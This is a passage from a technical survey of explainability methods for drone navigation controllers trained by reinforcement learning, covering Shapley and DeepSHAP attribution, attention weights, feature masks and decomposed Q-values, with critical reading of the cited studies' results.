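where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs in the group is |S|, and v(S) is the command when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change that i makes when it joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two inputs, both weights are 1/2, which gives the averages above.

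Beechey and Şimşek (2025) explain in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that no other way of dividing the total satisfies the same four fairness conditions. For example, the scores must add up to the whole change, and an input that never makes a difference must score zero.

The tree's score of −27 is an average over situations, one of which (a tree ahead and the goal straight behind it) never occurred on this flight. The score therefore differs from the effect of removing the tree and leaving the goal where it is, which raises the command by 30, from −16 to 14. To find out what the drone would have done without the tree, one should run the network on that input.

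The signs show whether each input turned the drone left or right, and a ranking of the inputs would omit this. The bearing's 7 means that the goal's position was turning the drone to the right, but the tree had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

Scoring two inputs exactly takes four runs of the network, and each further input doubles that number. On the drone that Dutta and colleagues flew, the depth image alone contains 20,736 distances, so scoring each of them exactly would take a number of runs more than 6,000 digits long.

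### DeepSHAP

Researchers have to approximate Shapley values for a real controller. Most work uses SHAP, a family of approximations that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Saulières found two versions in use in explainable reinforcement learning. Kernel SHAP works on any model and runs it on a limited sample of input groups. DeepSHAP works only on neural networks but is much faster, because it uses the values inside the network instead of running it repeatedly.

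DeepSHAP runs the network on the reference input and then on the actual input, storing the value of every unit each time. Working backwards from the command, it divides the change in each unit's output between the two runs by the change in that unit's input. To score an input, it multiplies these ratios along each path from the input to the command, then adds up the results for all the paths. One backward pass through the network produces all the scores.

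The gradient, which measures how much the command would respond to a tiny change in an input, takes less computation than DeepSHAP but can miss inputs that matter. He, Aouf and Song (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning*, give an example. A unit's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output has changed by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the curve is flat there, so the input gets no credit. DeepSHAP divides the change in output, 1, by the change in input, 2, and multiplies the ratio by 2, which gives the input full credit. The same problem can occur when a drone avoids a tree. The tree matters most when the drone is already turning as hard as it can, but moving the tree a centimetre closer then wouldn't change the command, so a gradient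 method would give the tree a score of zero.

DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values only for a fully linear network. For any other network, its scores still add up to the whole change but may divide it differently between the inputs, so a correct total does not show that the division is right. In the example above, −24 for the image and 4 for the bearing would also add up to −20.

### A heat map and a sentence

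He and colleagues trained a drone to fly between obstacles to a goal, then built two kinds of explanation from its DeepSHAP scores. Their paper is the published version of the 2020 work mentioned earlier, and they say it is the first to test an explainable drone navigation system of this kind in real flight.

The network passes the depth image through convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and produce a coarse map of where each filter responded. It then averages each map into a single number that measures how strongly the filter responded across the image. It combines these averages with six other numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, the drone's forward and vertical speeds, and its turn rate. The remaining layers convert these inputs into a forward speed, a climb rate and a turn rate. Training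 took about eight hours and 1,000 simulated flights over a field of scattered stones, after which the drone reached its goal in about 80% of attempts.

The averaging step makes attribution manageable because DeepSHAP only has to score a handful of image features and six flight values, rather than every pixel. To turn the image features back into a picture, He and colleagues multiply each filter's map by that filter's score and add the maps together. They call the result SHAP-CAM. It is a variant of Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method that weights the same maps by gradients.

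Such a heat map can highlight parts of the image that did not affect the drone's command. Each score applies to a whole filter, and the bright areas show where that filter responded. If one filter responds to both an obstacle and the grass in front of it, both light up, even if only the obstacle affected the command. The filter that contributed to a command to climb, for example, responded to both a stone and some of the ground.

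The second explanation is a sentence built from a template. The software compares each of the three commands with the command for the reference input and describes it as higher, lower or about the same, in phrases such as "slow down, maintain the altitude and turn right". It then gives the two highest-scoring inputs as the reason.

The reference input affects the wording of the explanations as well as the scores. He et al. chose a depth image taken at the normal flying height with nothing in the way, and flight values for a drone that has just taken off, 70 m from a goal straight ahead. For this input the network commanded 3.71 m/s forwards and a turn of 4.15 degrees per second to the right, although nothing in the scene calls for a turn. At the first step of one simulated flight, the explanation began with "slow down" even though the drone had only just taken off. "Slow down" here means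 a command below 3.71 m/s, whatever the drone's current speed, but a pilot would have no way of knowing that.

Later in the same flight, the template worked better. At step 53 the drone was close to a stone, and it slowed, climbed and turned right, mainly because of image features. He and colleagues looked at the filters' maps to identify these features. The one that contributed most to slowing down responded to both edges of the stone. The one behind the right turn responded to the stone's right edge and the free space beside it. These responses make sense for getting round a stone, but people named the features by looking at a few maps and deciding what they resembled.

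For developers, He and colleagues also combined the scores from 20 flights, which covered 2,858 time steps, or just under five minutes of flying. Image features contributed most to the forward speed, followed by the drone's current speed. The distance to the goal contributed most to the vertical speed. For turning, the angle to the goal contributed more than any image feature. In the 2020 version, they also plotted the scores against the input values and found two patterns that an engineer would want from a steering rule. The further the goal lay to one side, the more the score for the goal's angle favoured a turn that way. The faster the drone was already turning, the more the score for its turning speed favoured slowing the turn.

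A ranking of the inputs averaged over whole flights probably reflects the many steps with nothing close ahead. The few dozen steps on which a collision depends can have a completely different ranking and barely affect the average. The average therefore doesn't show that this drone steers mainly by the goal and only secondarily by obstacles. A certifier who wants a global explanation of how the drone avoids trees would need an average over the steps near trees.

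### Ten, eleven and twelve seconds

For the real flights, He and colleagues trained the network again in a different simulator, with trees as obstacles and the same flight software as their real drone. They fixed the height at 5 m and limited the speed to 1 m/s, so the network controlled only forward speed and turn rate. In simulation, the new network reached the goal in 46 of 50 flights. They then flew it outdoors without further changes, towards a goal 35 m away behind a large tree, and four of five flights succeeded. The global analysis of 2,858 steps covers the earlier network, not the one flown outdoors.

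They explained three moments of one successful flight.

| Time | Turn command | Highest-scoring inputs | In the depth image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 23.3 degrees per second left | Two image features | Tree ahead, with the heat map bright along its edge |
| 11 s | 10.2 degrees per second left | Image features | Tree still in view after a slight turn |
| 12 s | Right | Angle to the goal, then one image feature | Tree out of view |

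At 10 seconds the drone is turning hard in response to part of the image, which the heat map locates at the edge of the tree. A second later it has moved forward about a metre and turned perhaps 15 to 20 degrees. The tree still accounts for most of the turn command, but the command has more than halved. At 12 seconds the drone turns right, back towards the goal.

The explanation for the last moment is the most informative because it exposes a weakness. The tree has left the picture but is still close to the drone's right side. The network has no memory of earlier images, so once the tree is out of view, nothing in its input counters the turn toward the goal. He and colleagues noticed uneven steering as the drone went round the tree, and attributed it to the camera's limited field of view and the change from simulation to reality. An engineer who saw "angle to the goal" as the top reason one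 second after a hard avoidance turn would have good grounds to widen the camera's view or give the network a memory.

The method couldn't explain the drone's forward speed. The drone flew at 1 m/s at all three moments, and 1 m/s was also the command for the reference image, so there was no difference to divide among the inputs. Because attribution explains only differences from the reference, it couldn't show why the drone didn't slow down in front of a tree.

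In the 2020 version, He and colleagues wrote that some of the explanations didn't make sense, which they thought was because the network still needed improvement. They also pointed out that attributions don't show how the network combines its inputs to produce an output. The published version still calls the method's explanations "pretty shallow".

### The scores over a whole flight

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, revised 2023), Hickling, Aouf and Spencer followed the scores from step to step instead of picking out individual moments. Their drone flew only in simulation. Its network received five successive depth images and the goal's bearing and distance, and it controlled forward speed and turn rate. Since the drone flew at full speed almost all the time, they concentrated on the turn rate.

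The researchers first scored every pixel. When a column stood in the drone's way, the pixels on the column's right side had scores that favoured a right turn, and those on its left side favoured a left turn. This pattern is reasonable, but a person can't tell from the picture which side outweighs the other. So they added up the scores for the whole image, which left three numbers per step, for the image, the bearing and the distance.

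When the three scores are plotted over a run, the distance to the goal has almost no effect on turning, as expected, because it contains no information about direction. The bearing's score tracked the bearing itself and always favoured turning back towards the goal. The image's score rose when an obstacle was in the way. Between steps 25 and 33, these two scores favoured opposite turns, like the −27 and 7 in the invented example. Avoiding the obstacle had taken the drone off its line, so the bearing's score grew, but the image's score stayed high enough to keep the drone from turning back into the obstacle.

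Hickling and colleagues also checked whether the three scores added up to the turn the network had commanded. The total matched except for a small leftward gap that stayed constant throughout the run. The researchers interpreted this gap as the network's tendency to turn slightly left without any outside input. A developer watching flights could easily miss this tendency, because the bearing input keeps correcting it.

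Their interpretation may well be right, but the gap could also come from the reference states. Shapley scores add up to the network's output minus the reference output, so a constant gap between their sum and the network's output is the reference output. Here the reference was a sample of simulated states. If the goals in that sample lay more often to the left, a network with no bias towards either side would show the same gap. A developer could settle the matter by giving the network each state and then its mirror image. If the two turn commands don't cancel out, the network itself is biased. The same test would suit the network in He and colleagues' study, which turned at 4.15 degrees per second towards no particular target.

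### What the scores cost in flight

The network that Hickling and colleagues trained took about 0.05 seconds to make each decision. Explaining a decision by scoring all 163,840 pixel values took 13.3 seconds per step, about 250 times as long. (The researchers give about 21 seconds elsewhere.) A drone flying at 3 m/s covers 40 m in 13.3 seconds, so it would be far past a tree before the explanation of its left turn was ready.

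Their solution was to split the network in two. The first part turns the depth images into 48 numbers, and the second combines these with the bearing and the distance to produce a command. DeepSHAP runs only on the second part, where it scores 48 values for the image. This took 0.019 seconds. Producing a command and scoring the inputs takes about 0.075 seconds in total, fast enough for 13 cycles a second on the computer they used. A small drone's computer may well be slower.

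The 48 numbers don't correspond to locations in the image, so their scores can't produce a heat map. Adding them up gives only a total for the whole image. An explanation produced in flight can therefore attribute a turn to the image, but not to a particular object in it, such as a tree.

That is enough to give a pilot a short cue. An accident investigator has time to compute the pixel scores if they choose sensibly which moments to score. Scoring takes 13.3 seconds per step, so a 20-minute flight at 12 steps a second would take more than two days to score completely, but the thirty or so steps in one left turn would take under seven minutes.

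### Scores as an alarm

Hickling and colleagues also trained two further networks to examine the scores and raise an alarm if someone tampers with the depth images. Tampering that a person can hardly see in the image may still change the pattern of scores, and it can steer a drone off course. In their simulations, the drone completed its course in 35% of runs with tampered images, against 97% normally. However, the tampered runs were flown without a safety aid that pushes the drone away from known obstacles, and without that aid the completion rate was 80% even on clean images.

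The detector that used pixel scores classified 80% of the images correctly, but each set of scores took 13.3 seconds to produce. The detector that used the 48 hidden values over ten steps was correct in about 91% of cases and ran fast enough to check every step.

An accuracy of 91% is less useful than it sounds. Detector tests of this kind typically use a balanced mix, and the 80% figure comes from 1,000 clean and 1,000 tampered images. On a real flight, tampering would be rare. Suppose that one frame in 1,000 is tampered with, and that the detector misses 9% of tampered frames and raises a false alarm on 9% of clean ones. Out of a million frames:

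| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 1,000 | 910 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 89,910 |

Of the 90,820 alarms, 910 (about 1%) are real. In this design, the drone stops when the detector raises an alarm. At ten frames a second, it would have a false alarm nearly every second on an ordinary flight. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 9% to about 0.09%. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, but the benefit would be limited because successive frames look alike, so a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next.

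Detectors trained on the scores can often distinguish normal operation from tampering, so the scores do contain information about how the network arrives at its commands. But a detector only needs the pattern of scores to change during tampering, so it would work equally well if the scores consistently credited the wrong inputs.

### What has improved since

These results are several years old. Work from 2025 and 2026 has made progress on some of their weaknesses, but little of it involves drones.

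An attribution may reflect a peculiarity of one trained network rather than a general way of avoiding obstacles. To check this, Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025) trained four networks independently on the same task in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*. Their simulated drone flew through tunnels containing columns and received only optic flow, the apparent motion of things across its field of view, which honeybees also rely on in flight. They recorded flights by one network, computed SHAP scores for all four on the recorded inputs, and compared the patterns. All four gave the most weight to the nearest edges of obstacles, where the optic flow changes abruptly. The middle of the nearest obstacle and the closest parts of the walls also scored high.

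Agreement among four networks is better evidence than a heat map from one. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, found that their imitating networks took identical actions but ranked their inputs differently. The two results are compatible, because the four drones agreed on a broad region of the image, and networks can do that while differing in detail. Rajbhandari and colleagues used the size of each score and dropped its sign, so the maps show that an edge mattered but not whether it favoured left or right.

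*CMRL* (Hong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used heat maps to compare two controllers that had learned to avoid obstacles from depth images. Among columns 1 to 5 cm thick, the new controller reached its goal in 77% of simulated flights and the older one in 30%. Grad-CAM heat maps suggest a possible reason, since the new controller's maps were brighter on thin and distant obstacles, while the older one's were faint or spread out over the background. This is a good use of attribution for a developer because it connects a known failure with something that training might correct. The new controller also had a memory, and extending it from a single step to one second raised success from 62% to 81% in scenes with obstacles of mixed sizes. This supports the diagnosis one could have drawn from the 2021 tree flight.

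The heat maps are weaker evidence than the success rates. Hong and colleagues present them as a qualitative illustration on selected scenes. Before training the final policy, they had trained the image-processing part of the network separately to reproduce depth images with thickened obstacle edges. Bright edges on the heat map may therefore reflect that earlier training as much as what the policy learned about turning. Grad-CAM also relies on gradients, so it can miss an input whose effect has already reached its maximum.

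The largest advance in speed has come from outside robotics. Beechey and Şimşek train a second network to predict the Shapley values of the first. Training is slow, but the second network can then predict all the values for a new situation in a single pass. In a small code-breaking game with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, the average squared error fell below 0.01. They also tried three much larger versions of the game, with 24, 30 and 36 inputs. All three needed about the same amount of training, although the largest has at least 280 billion states. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, so they showed that training converges, but the accuracy of the predictions remains unknown.

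Their method also leaves out inputs differently. It averages over the situations that the policy actually encounters and that match the remaining inputs, rather than substituting a value from a fixed reference image. For the drone at the tree, leaving out the bearing would mean averaging over the bearings the drone encounters with such a tree in view. This avoids improbable combinations of inputs and the need to pick a reference by hand, a choice that can change the scores considerably, as a later section shows.

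Beechey and Şimşek also distinguish an input's effect on the action from its effect on the outcome, which is the total reward that follows. That distinction would be valuable for safety, because an input can change the turn command a lot without changing the chance of a collision. But they define the effect on the outcome by hiding the input for only one decision. A drone that makes twelve decisions a second would correct itself at the next one, so the outcome scores would probably be close to zero for nearly every step of a flight. The method would also need more development before it suits drones, because the experiments used a fixed set of actions, and Beechey and Şimşek name continuous inputs, such as distances in a depth image, as an open difficulty.

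Other recent work applies the earlier solutions in new settings. *ReShap* (2026), which doesn't deal with drones, compresses images into a small set of features before scoring them, much as Hickling did with 48 values. In air traffic control, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) applies gradient scores to a policy for steering around a no-fly zone. Safety and the goal have similar weight early in the flight, and the goal dominates for the last 115 steps, after the aircraft has passed the zone. The drone at the tree showed the same shift at 12 seconds. The recurrence is reassuring, but anyone would have guessed this pattern, and a method that simply highlighted the nearest important object would also have produced it.

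For drones, the improvement is therefore mostly in what developers can learn on the ground. Rajbhandari and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. Hong and colleagues flew their controller through a forest, past poles 2 cm thick, but they used their heat maps to compare networks rather than to explain that flight. Some researchers now build the weights into the controller instead of computing scores afterwards. In *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated city drone assigns a weight to each of seven groups of inputs, including wind and obstacle distance, every time it makes a decision.

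## Can a network be built to show what it attends to?

Some researchers have tried to avoid using a separate attribution method by building networks that compute readable attention weights to produce each command. The most common design is self-attention. Engineers can record its weights in flight with almost no extra computation, because the network already computes them, but it is less clear that the weights explain why the drone turned.

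### From a depth image to attention weights

Self-attention compares every item with every other, which is impractical when the items are single pixels. An image of 20,736 distances, like the one from Dutta and colleagues' drone, would need about 430 million weights. The network therefore starts with convolutional layers, which turn the depth image into a stack of coarse maps. At each position, the values from all the maps form a list of numbers, called a node, that describes one region of the image. One node might describe the trunk of the tree and another the gap to its left. A grid of 10 by 10 regions gives 100 nodes and 10,000 weights.

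For each node, the network computes three further lists, by multiplying the node's numbers by three matrices that it learned in training. Two of them, the query and the key, determine the weights. The third, the value, is the content that other nodes receive. To score how strongly the trunk draws on the gap, the network multiplies the trunk's query by the gap's key, number by number, and adds up the results. A function called softmax then normalises the trunk's scores. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the resulting weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Finally, the network replaces the trunk's content with the weighted average of all the values. For all nodes at once, this is

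new nodes = softmax(QKᵀ)V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the nodes' queries, keys and values. Here is the calculation for just two nodes, with invented numbers:

| Node | Query | Key | Value | Score with trunk | Score with gap | Weight on trunk | Weight on gap | New content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Gap | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 7.8 |

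The trunk's score with the gap is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and its score with itself is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. Since e³ is 20.1 and e¹ is 2.7, the gap gets 20.1/22.8 = 0.88 of the weight. The trunk's new content is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 10 = 9.0.

The gap would be bright on a heat map of these weights, since both nodes draw mainly on it. The map wouldn't show whether the gap favoured a left or right turn, because attention weights, unlike Shapley values, have no sign. Positions also become less meaningful after the first round, because the trunk's node now holds mostly content from the gap. If the network repeats the process, a high weight on the trunk's position will partly be a weight on the gap.

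A node can't draw strongly on many regions at once because its weights add up to 1. Designers therefore run several "heads" side by side, each with its own three matrices, and join their outputs. One head might concentrate on near obstacles and another on open space, though the heads need not specialise in ways people would recognise.

### Fewer crashes in simulation

*Interpretable UAV Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Olshanskyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller for a simulated drone built around self-attention with three heads. The network received five successive depth images and estimated a Q-value for each of four manoeuvres: fly forwards at 1 m/s, fly forwards at 2 m/s, or turn 30 degrees left or right and then fly forwards at 1 m/s. The drone had no destination and only had to keep flying without hitting anything. In an earlier version, the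 two turns included no forward motion, and the drone learned to collect rewards by spinning on the spot.

The reward depends on β, the shortest distance in a central patch covering 20% of the depth image's width and 20% of its height.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| β below 3 m | −3 / (β + 0.5) |
| β above 3 m | 3 + β/5 |
| Collision | −10 |

The drone's reward is −3/1.5 = −2 with 1 m of open space ahead and 3 + 1 = 4 with 5 m. The patch covers only 4% of the image, so a trunk just outside it doesn't lower the reward until the drone hits it.

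For comparison, Thomas and colleagues trained a second controller with the same reward but an ordinary convolutional network. They tested both controllers for 1,000 steps in each of three simulated settings: the training environment, a new one full of cylindrical and rectangular beams, and the training environment with rain, snow and falling leaves.

| Setting | Crashes, attention | Crashes, convolutional | Average reward, attention | Average reward, convolutional |
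|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 0 | 8 | 2.406 | 2.459 |
| Beams | 1 | 5 | 2.16 | 2.319 |
| Bad weather | 1 | 10 | −7.809 | −7.83 |

(The text of the paper gives nine crashes, not eight, for the convolutional network in the training environment.)

The difference between 2 and 23 crashes is large, but Thomas and colleagues tested only one trained network of each design, so luck in training could explain some of it. The crashes also may not be independent. In training, the drone returned to its starting point after each crash. If it did so in the tests too, a single flaw in what it had learned could have caused several crashes at the same spot.

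The average rewards are almost equal, and the convolutional network did slightly better in two of the three settings. Thomas and colleagues suggest that attention led to a more robust policy for the same reward, and say this needs further investigation. The rewards are close partly because eight crashes at −10 each lower an average over 1,000 steps by only 0.08. Thomas and colleagues attribute the averages in bad weather to the leaves, which the depth camera registers as very close obstacles. But without a collision the published formula can't give less than −6, and ten crashes would lower the average only to about −6.04, so the formula and the published averages can't both be right.

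### Two pictures

The crash counts are evidence of how well the controller avoids collisions, but they don't show that anyone can understand it, since a network can fly well with weights that mean nothing to a person. Thomas and colleagues base their claim that the controller is interpretable on two pictures, one from bad weather and one from the training environment, with the attention weights marked in green.

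In the pictures, much of the attention falls on the walls furthest from the drone. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was focusing on distances that would raise its reward. In the training environment, however, they call the placement "sub-par", because the opening next to the walls would have been a better target. The attention controller never crashed in that environment. The picture may show a weakness that didn't emerge in 1,000 steps. Or the weights may have had little to do with the choice of manoeuvre, in which case it would be misleading to judge the controller by them.

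To help decide between these possibilities, one could move all the weight on the far wall to the other regions and check whether a different manoeuvre then has the highest Q-value. Thomas and colleagues did not run this test. They conclude that the controller is interpretable and so suitable for safety-critical vision systems, but two pictures are far too little evidence for that. A picture also leaves out most of the weights. Three heads produce 30,000 weights for 100 regions, and someone has to decide how to reduce these to one brightness per region.

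### The dispute over attention

Researchers studying language models had started arguing about such pictures two years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read a text, such as a film review, and use attention weights to combine its words into a verdict. They reasoned that if the weights explain the verdict, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the verdict.

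Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores averaged 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In one negative review the weights singled out the word "waste", a plausible explanation, but Jain and Wallace found other weights that singled out "was" and left the output unchanged. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

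The two-node example shows how this can happen. The weights made a big difference there because the values were 2 and 10. If both values had been 10, the average would have been 10 whatever the weights. Jain and Wallace suspect a similar cause in their networks, which read the whole text before assigning weights, so each word's position already holds information about the other words. In a simpler network that didn't mix the words first, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. On a drone, the convolutional layers do some of this mixing, because neighbouring regions overlap.

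Attention explained the output better when a few words determined it. In hospital notes about patients with diabetes, for example, changing the attention weights changed the output considerably. A drone facing a single tree in an open field may be closer to this case than one flying through a dense wood.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed, and hadn't shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

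They proposed several tests, starting with whether a network needs to learn its attention weights at all. They fixed all the weights at equal values and trained the network again. On news articles, its score (out of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights can't have explained much there. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that considers each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal ones, which suggests that the learned weights record which words matter.

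Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to match the original's outputs with attention as different as possible. This worked, although the attention weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found and were usually poor guides for the simpler network. The result still supports a good part of the original criticism, because two trained networks can give nearly the same outputs with clearly different attention. An accident investigator needs a single faithful account of a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible account, but that their result should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful one.

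The equal-weights test would be easy to run on a drone. Thomas and colleagues compared a self-attention controller with a convolutional network, but the two differ in more than the attention weights. A third controller, with self-attention but all weights fixed at equal values, would show whether the learned weights contributed anything. If it crashed as rarely as the original self-attention controller, the green areas in the pictures would explain very little. The original improved steadily within a few hours of training, so training the third would not take long.

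Several later works support the critics, though they too deal mostly with text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that developers who want to know which inputs mattered have little reason to prefer attention, because other methods are designed to measure this. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, favored attention by considering only tasks where the weights agree well with measures of importance. They still concluded from experiments with people that attention doesn't work as an explanation that increases trust and reliance.

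*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) objects that the input to the attention step may not be the input to the model. This applies directly to drones, whose attention weights refer to the output of convolutional layers. Overlaying those weights on the scene treats them as if they referred to the scene itself.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) is more favourable. It urges great care, but accepts that attention weights can help diagnose a faulty model if they fall on the wrong parts of the data and someone knows which parts are right. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected the debate to continue for some time. Drone developers would probably do best to treat an attention map as a hint about what to test. For example, if the map gives little weight to a tree trunk straight ahead, it is worth testing whether the drone avoids other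 trunks.

### Policies that receive only part of the information

Jain and Wallace saw more promise in networks that select some inputs and discard the rest, because this design ensures that the selected inputs are responsible for the output. If the policy never receives the pixels of the sky, the drone can't have turned because of the sky, unless the selector examined the whole image to decide what to keep. In that case, the discarded pixels can still influence the command through the selector's decision. Selection also doesn't show which of the remaining pixels mattered.

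Zhuang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection*, select among the features that a network extracts from a depth image. They started from Huang and colleagues' controller, which had been trained with only other drones as obstacles. When they added four drone-shaped obstacles, 88.3% of the drones reached their goals, but when they added four cubes instead, only 67.8% did. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that the policy had come to depend on an obstacle's shape, which should matter far less than its distance.

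Their remedy is a mask that multiplies each feature by

m = w² / (w² + ε)

where w is a number set in training and ε is a tiny constant. If w is 0, the mask is 0 and the feature disappears. If w is, say, 0.5, the mask is almost exactly 1. To find the features to remove, the researchers added noise and blur to the depth images and penalised the network when its features, commands or Q-values changed as a result. Noise and blur don't move an obstacle, so a feature that reacts to them is probably incidental. The usual training objective kept the mask from removing everything. The network contains two such masks, which ended up removing about 58% and 68% of their features. Once trained, they are the same for every image, so they avoid the loophole.

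In a simulated forest with unfamiliar obstacles, all eight drones reached their goals in 96.0% of trials, compared with 29.6% for the original controller and 52.8% for the best of three attention modules. (Getting all eight home is a strict standard. If each drone succeeds 87.7% of the time, as with the original controller, and failures are independent, all eight succeed only 35% of the time.)

The mask is much weaker as an explanation. Zhuang and colleagues call the features it keeps "causal" but never show what any of them represents. Each feature can also combine information from across the image, so removing one doesn't make the network ignore a particular object. An investigator would learn only that more than half of the features, none of them identified, had no effect on the turn. Which features count as causal also depends on the disturbances used in training. Noise and blur don't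 turn a cube into a sphere, so the network had no direct reason to discard information about shape.

Most of the same researchers addressed that weakness a year later in *Learning Robust Policy for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance via Compact Causal Feature* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), by changing the obstacles and the background directly. Their training makes the features similar for a sphere in a playground and a cube in a forest, but different for a playground with an obstacle and one without. A mask then removes redundant features. They tested this in a simulated forest with 22 kinds of unfamiliar obstacle, placing four of them at random in each trial.

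| Method | All drones reach their goals | Individual drones reach their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.0% | 51.9% |
| Earlier method that separates causal from incidental features | 1.6% | 69.6% |
| Mask of Zhuang and colleagues | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| New method | 61.6% | 93.9% |

With the mask, the whole group had reached its goal in 96.0% of trials, but now it never did. The features the mask had selected therefore don't work for obstacles in general, and a certifier who had accepted the label "causal" would have expected too much of the mask.

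The new method's lead may also be partly due to having seen similar backgrounds in training. Its training included forest backgrounds, although Fan and colleagues list the forest as unseen, and the original controller's scores are identical to those it achieved after training in the playground alone. Against backgrounds that were new to both, the new method got every drone to its destination in 50.9% of trials in a canyon and 38.0% on a snowy mountain, while the original controller never did.

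A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues is more useful as an explanation. They retrained the original controller in the forest, one part at a time. Retraining the part that turns images into features raised the whole group's success rate from 0.0% to 43.2%, but retraining the part that chooses commands left it at 0.0%. The fault therefore lay mostly in how the network encoded the scene, so a developer would know which part to repair.

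Their simulator could also be used to answer more specific questions, because it can change an obstacle's shape or the background without changing anything else, including the drone's position. For example, someone could replace the tree with a square post at the same distance and see whether the drone still turns left. Fan and colleagues used these changes to train their controller, and they report success rates rather than the effect on individual commands.

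## Can the controller be rewritten in a form people can read?

Attribution scores and attention weights leave the network unchanged, but some researchers have tried to make the policy itself easier to read in one of two ways. One is to split the Q-value by goal, so that each manoeuvre has one score for safety and another for progress. The other is to copy the network's choices into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that ends in a command. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulated aircraft, and only a little comes from drones.

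### Splitting the Q-value by goal

If the reward has a part for progress and a part for safety, engineers can train a separate Q-value estimate for each, and

Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a)

The progress and safety parts add up to the full Q-value because a Q-value is an expected total, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But both parts have to be calculated for the same later behaviour. If the progress part were calculated as if the drone would always take the fastest manoeuvre from then on, and the safety part as if it would always take the safest, their sum would usually be more than the total reward the drone could earn.

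Take the drone in front of the tree, with a total of 8.1 for turning left and 7.9 for turning right. The split might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 9.6 | −4.0 | 5.6 |
| Turn left | 8.8 | −0.7 | 8.1 |
| Turn right | 8.9 | −1.0 | 7.9 |

Flying straight on is best for progress but worst overall, so the drone turned for safety. Compared with flying straight on, turning left loses 0.8 in progress and gains 3.3 in safety. The totals show only that left narrowly beat right, but the separate scores in the table show why. Right was slightly better for progress, but left was safer by 0.3, perhaps because it passed the trunk at a greater distance.

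The safety score doesn't identify the hazard, which could be the tree or a wall behind it. To find out, someone would have to run an attribution method on the safety part. Engineers also have to choose how finely to split the reward. Dutta and colleagues add up eleven terms, and eleven scores for every manoeuvre would be hard to read, so engineers would probably have to group the terms.

A controller with continuous output doesn't have a row for each manoeuvre. Engineers could use the critic network from training to score a few sample turn rates, but the actor network may not choose the turn rate the critic scores highest.

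### A separate safety score in simulated air traffic

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, tested the split on a simulated aircraft, not a drone. The aircraft chooses its own path to a target in two-dimensional airspace, while others fly fixed routes at constant speed. At each step it can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and turn left, turn right or keep its heading, giving nine possible manoeuvres. It earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 1 for a collision, 0.5 for coming too close to another aircraft, and 0.0001 for any other step. One network learned to estimate the future target and step rewards, and a second learned to estimate the future safety penalties.

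Wang and colleagues also used the safety scores as a filter. The controller discards any manoeuvre whose safety score is below the average for all nine, then picks the remaining one with the highest total. For comparison, they trained controllers with a single Q-value and no filter. Each kind of controller had two versions. One received data on all the other aircraft and trained with a fixed number of routes. The other received data on only the nearest three aircraft and trained with a varying number of routes. All the controllers flew the same 500 scenarios with five routes and 500 with ten.

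| Q-value | Other aircraft in the input | Collisions, 5 routes | Collisions, 10 routes | Average steps to target, 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | All | 5.2% | 15.0% | 203 |
| Split | All | 3.0% | 11.8% | 325 |
| Single | Nearest three | 7.0% | 11.8% | 217 |
| Split | Nearest three | 0.6% | 2.0% | 316 |

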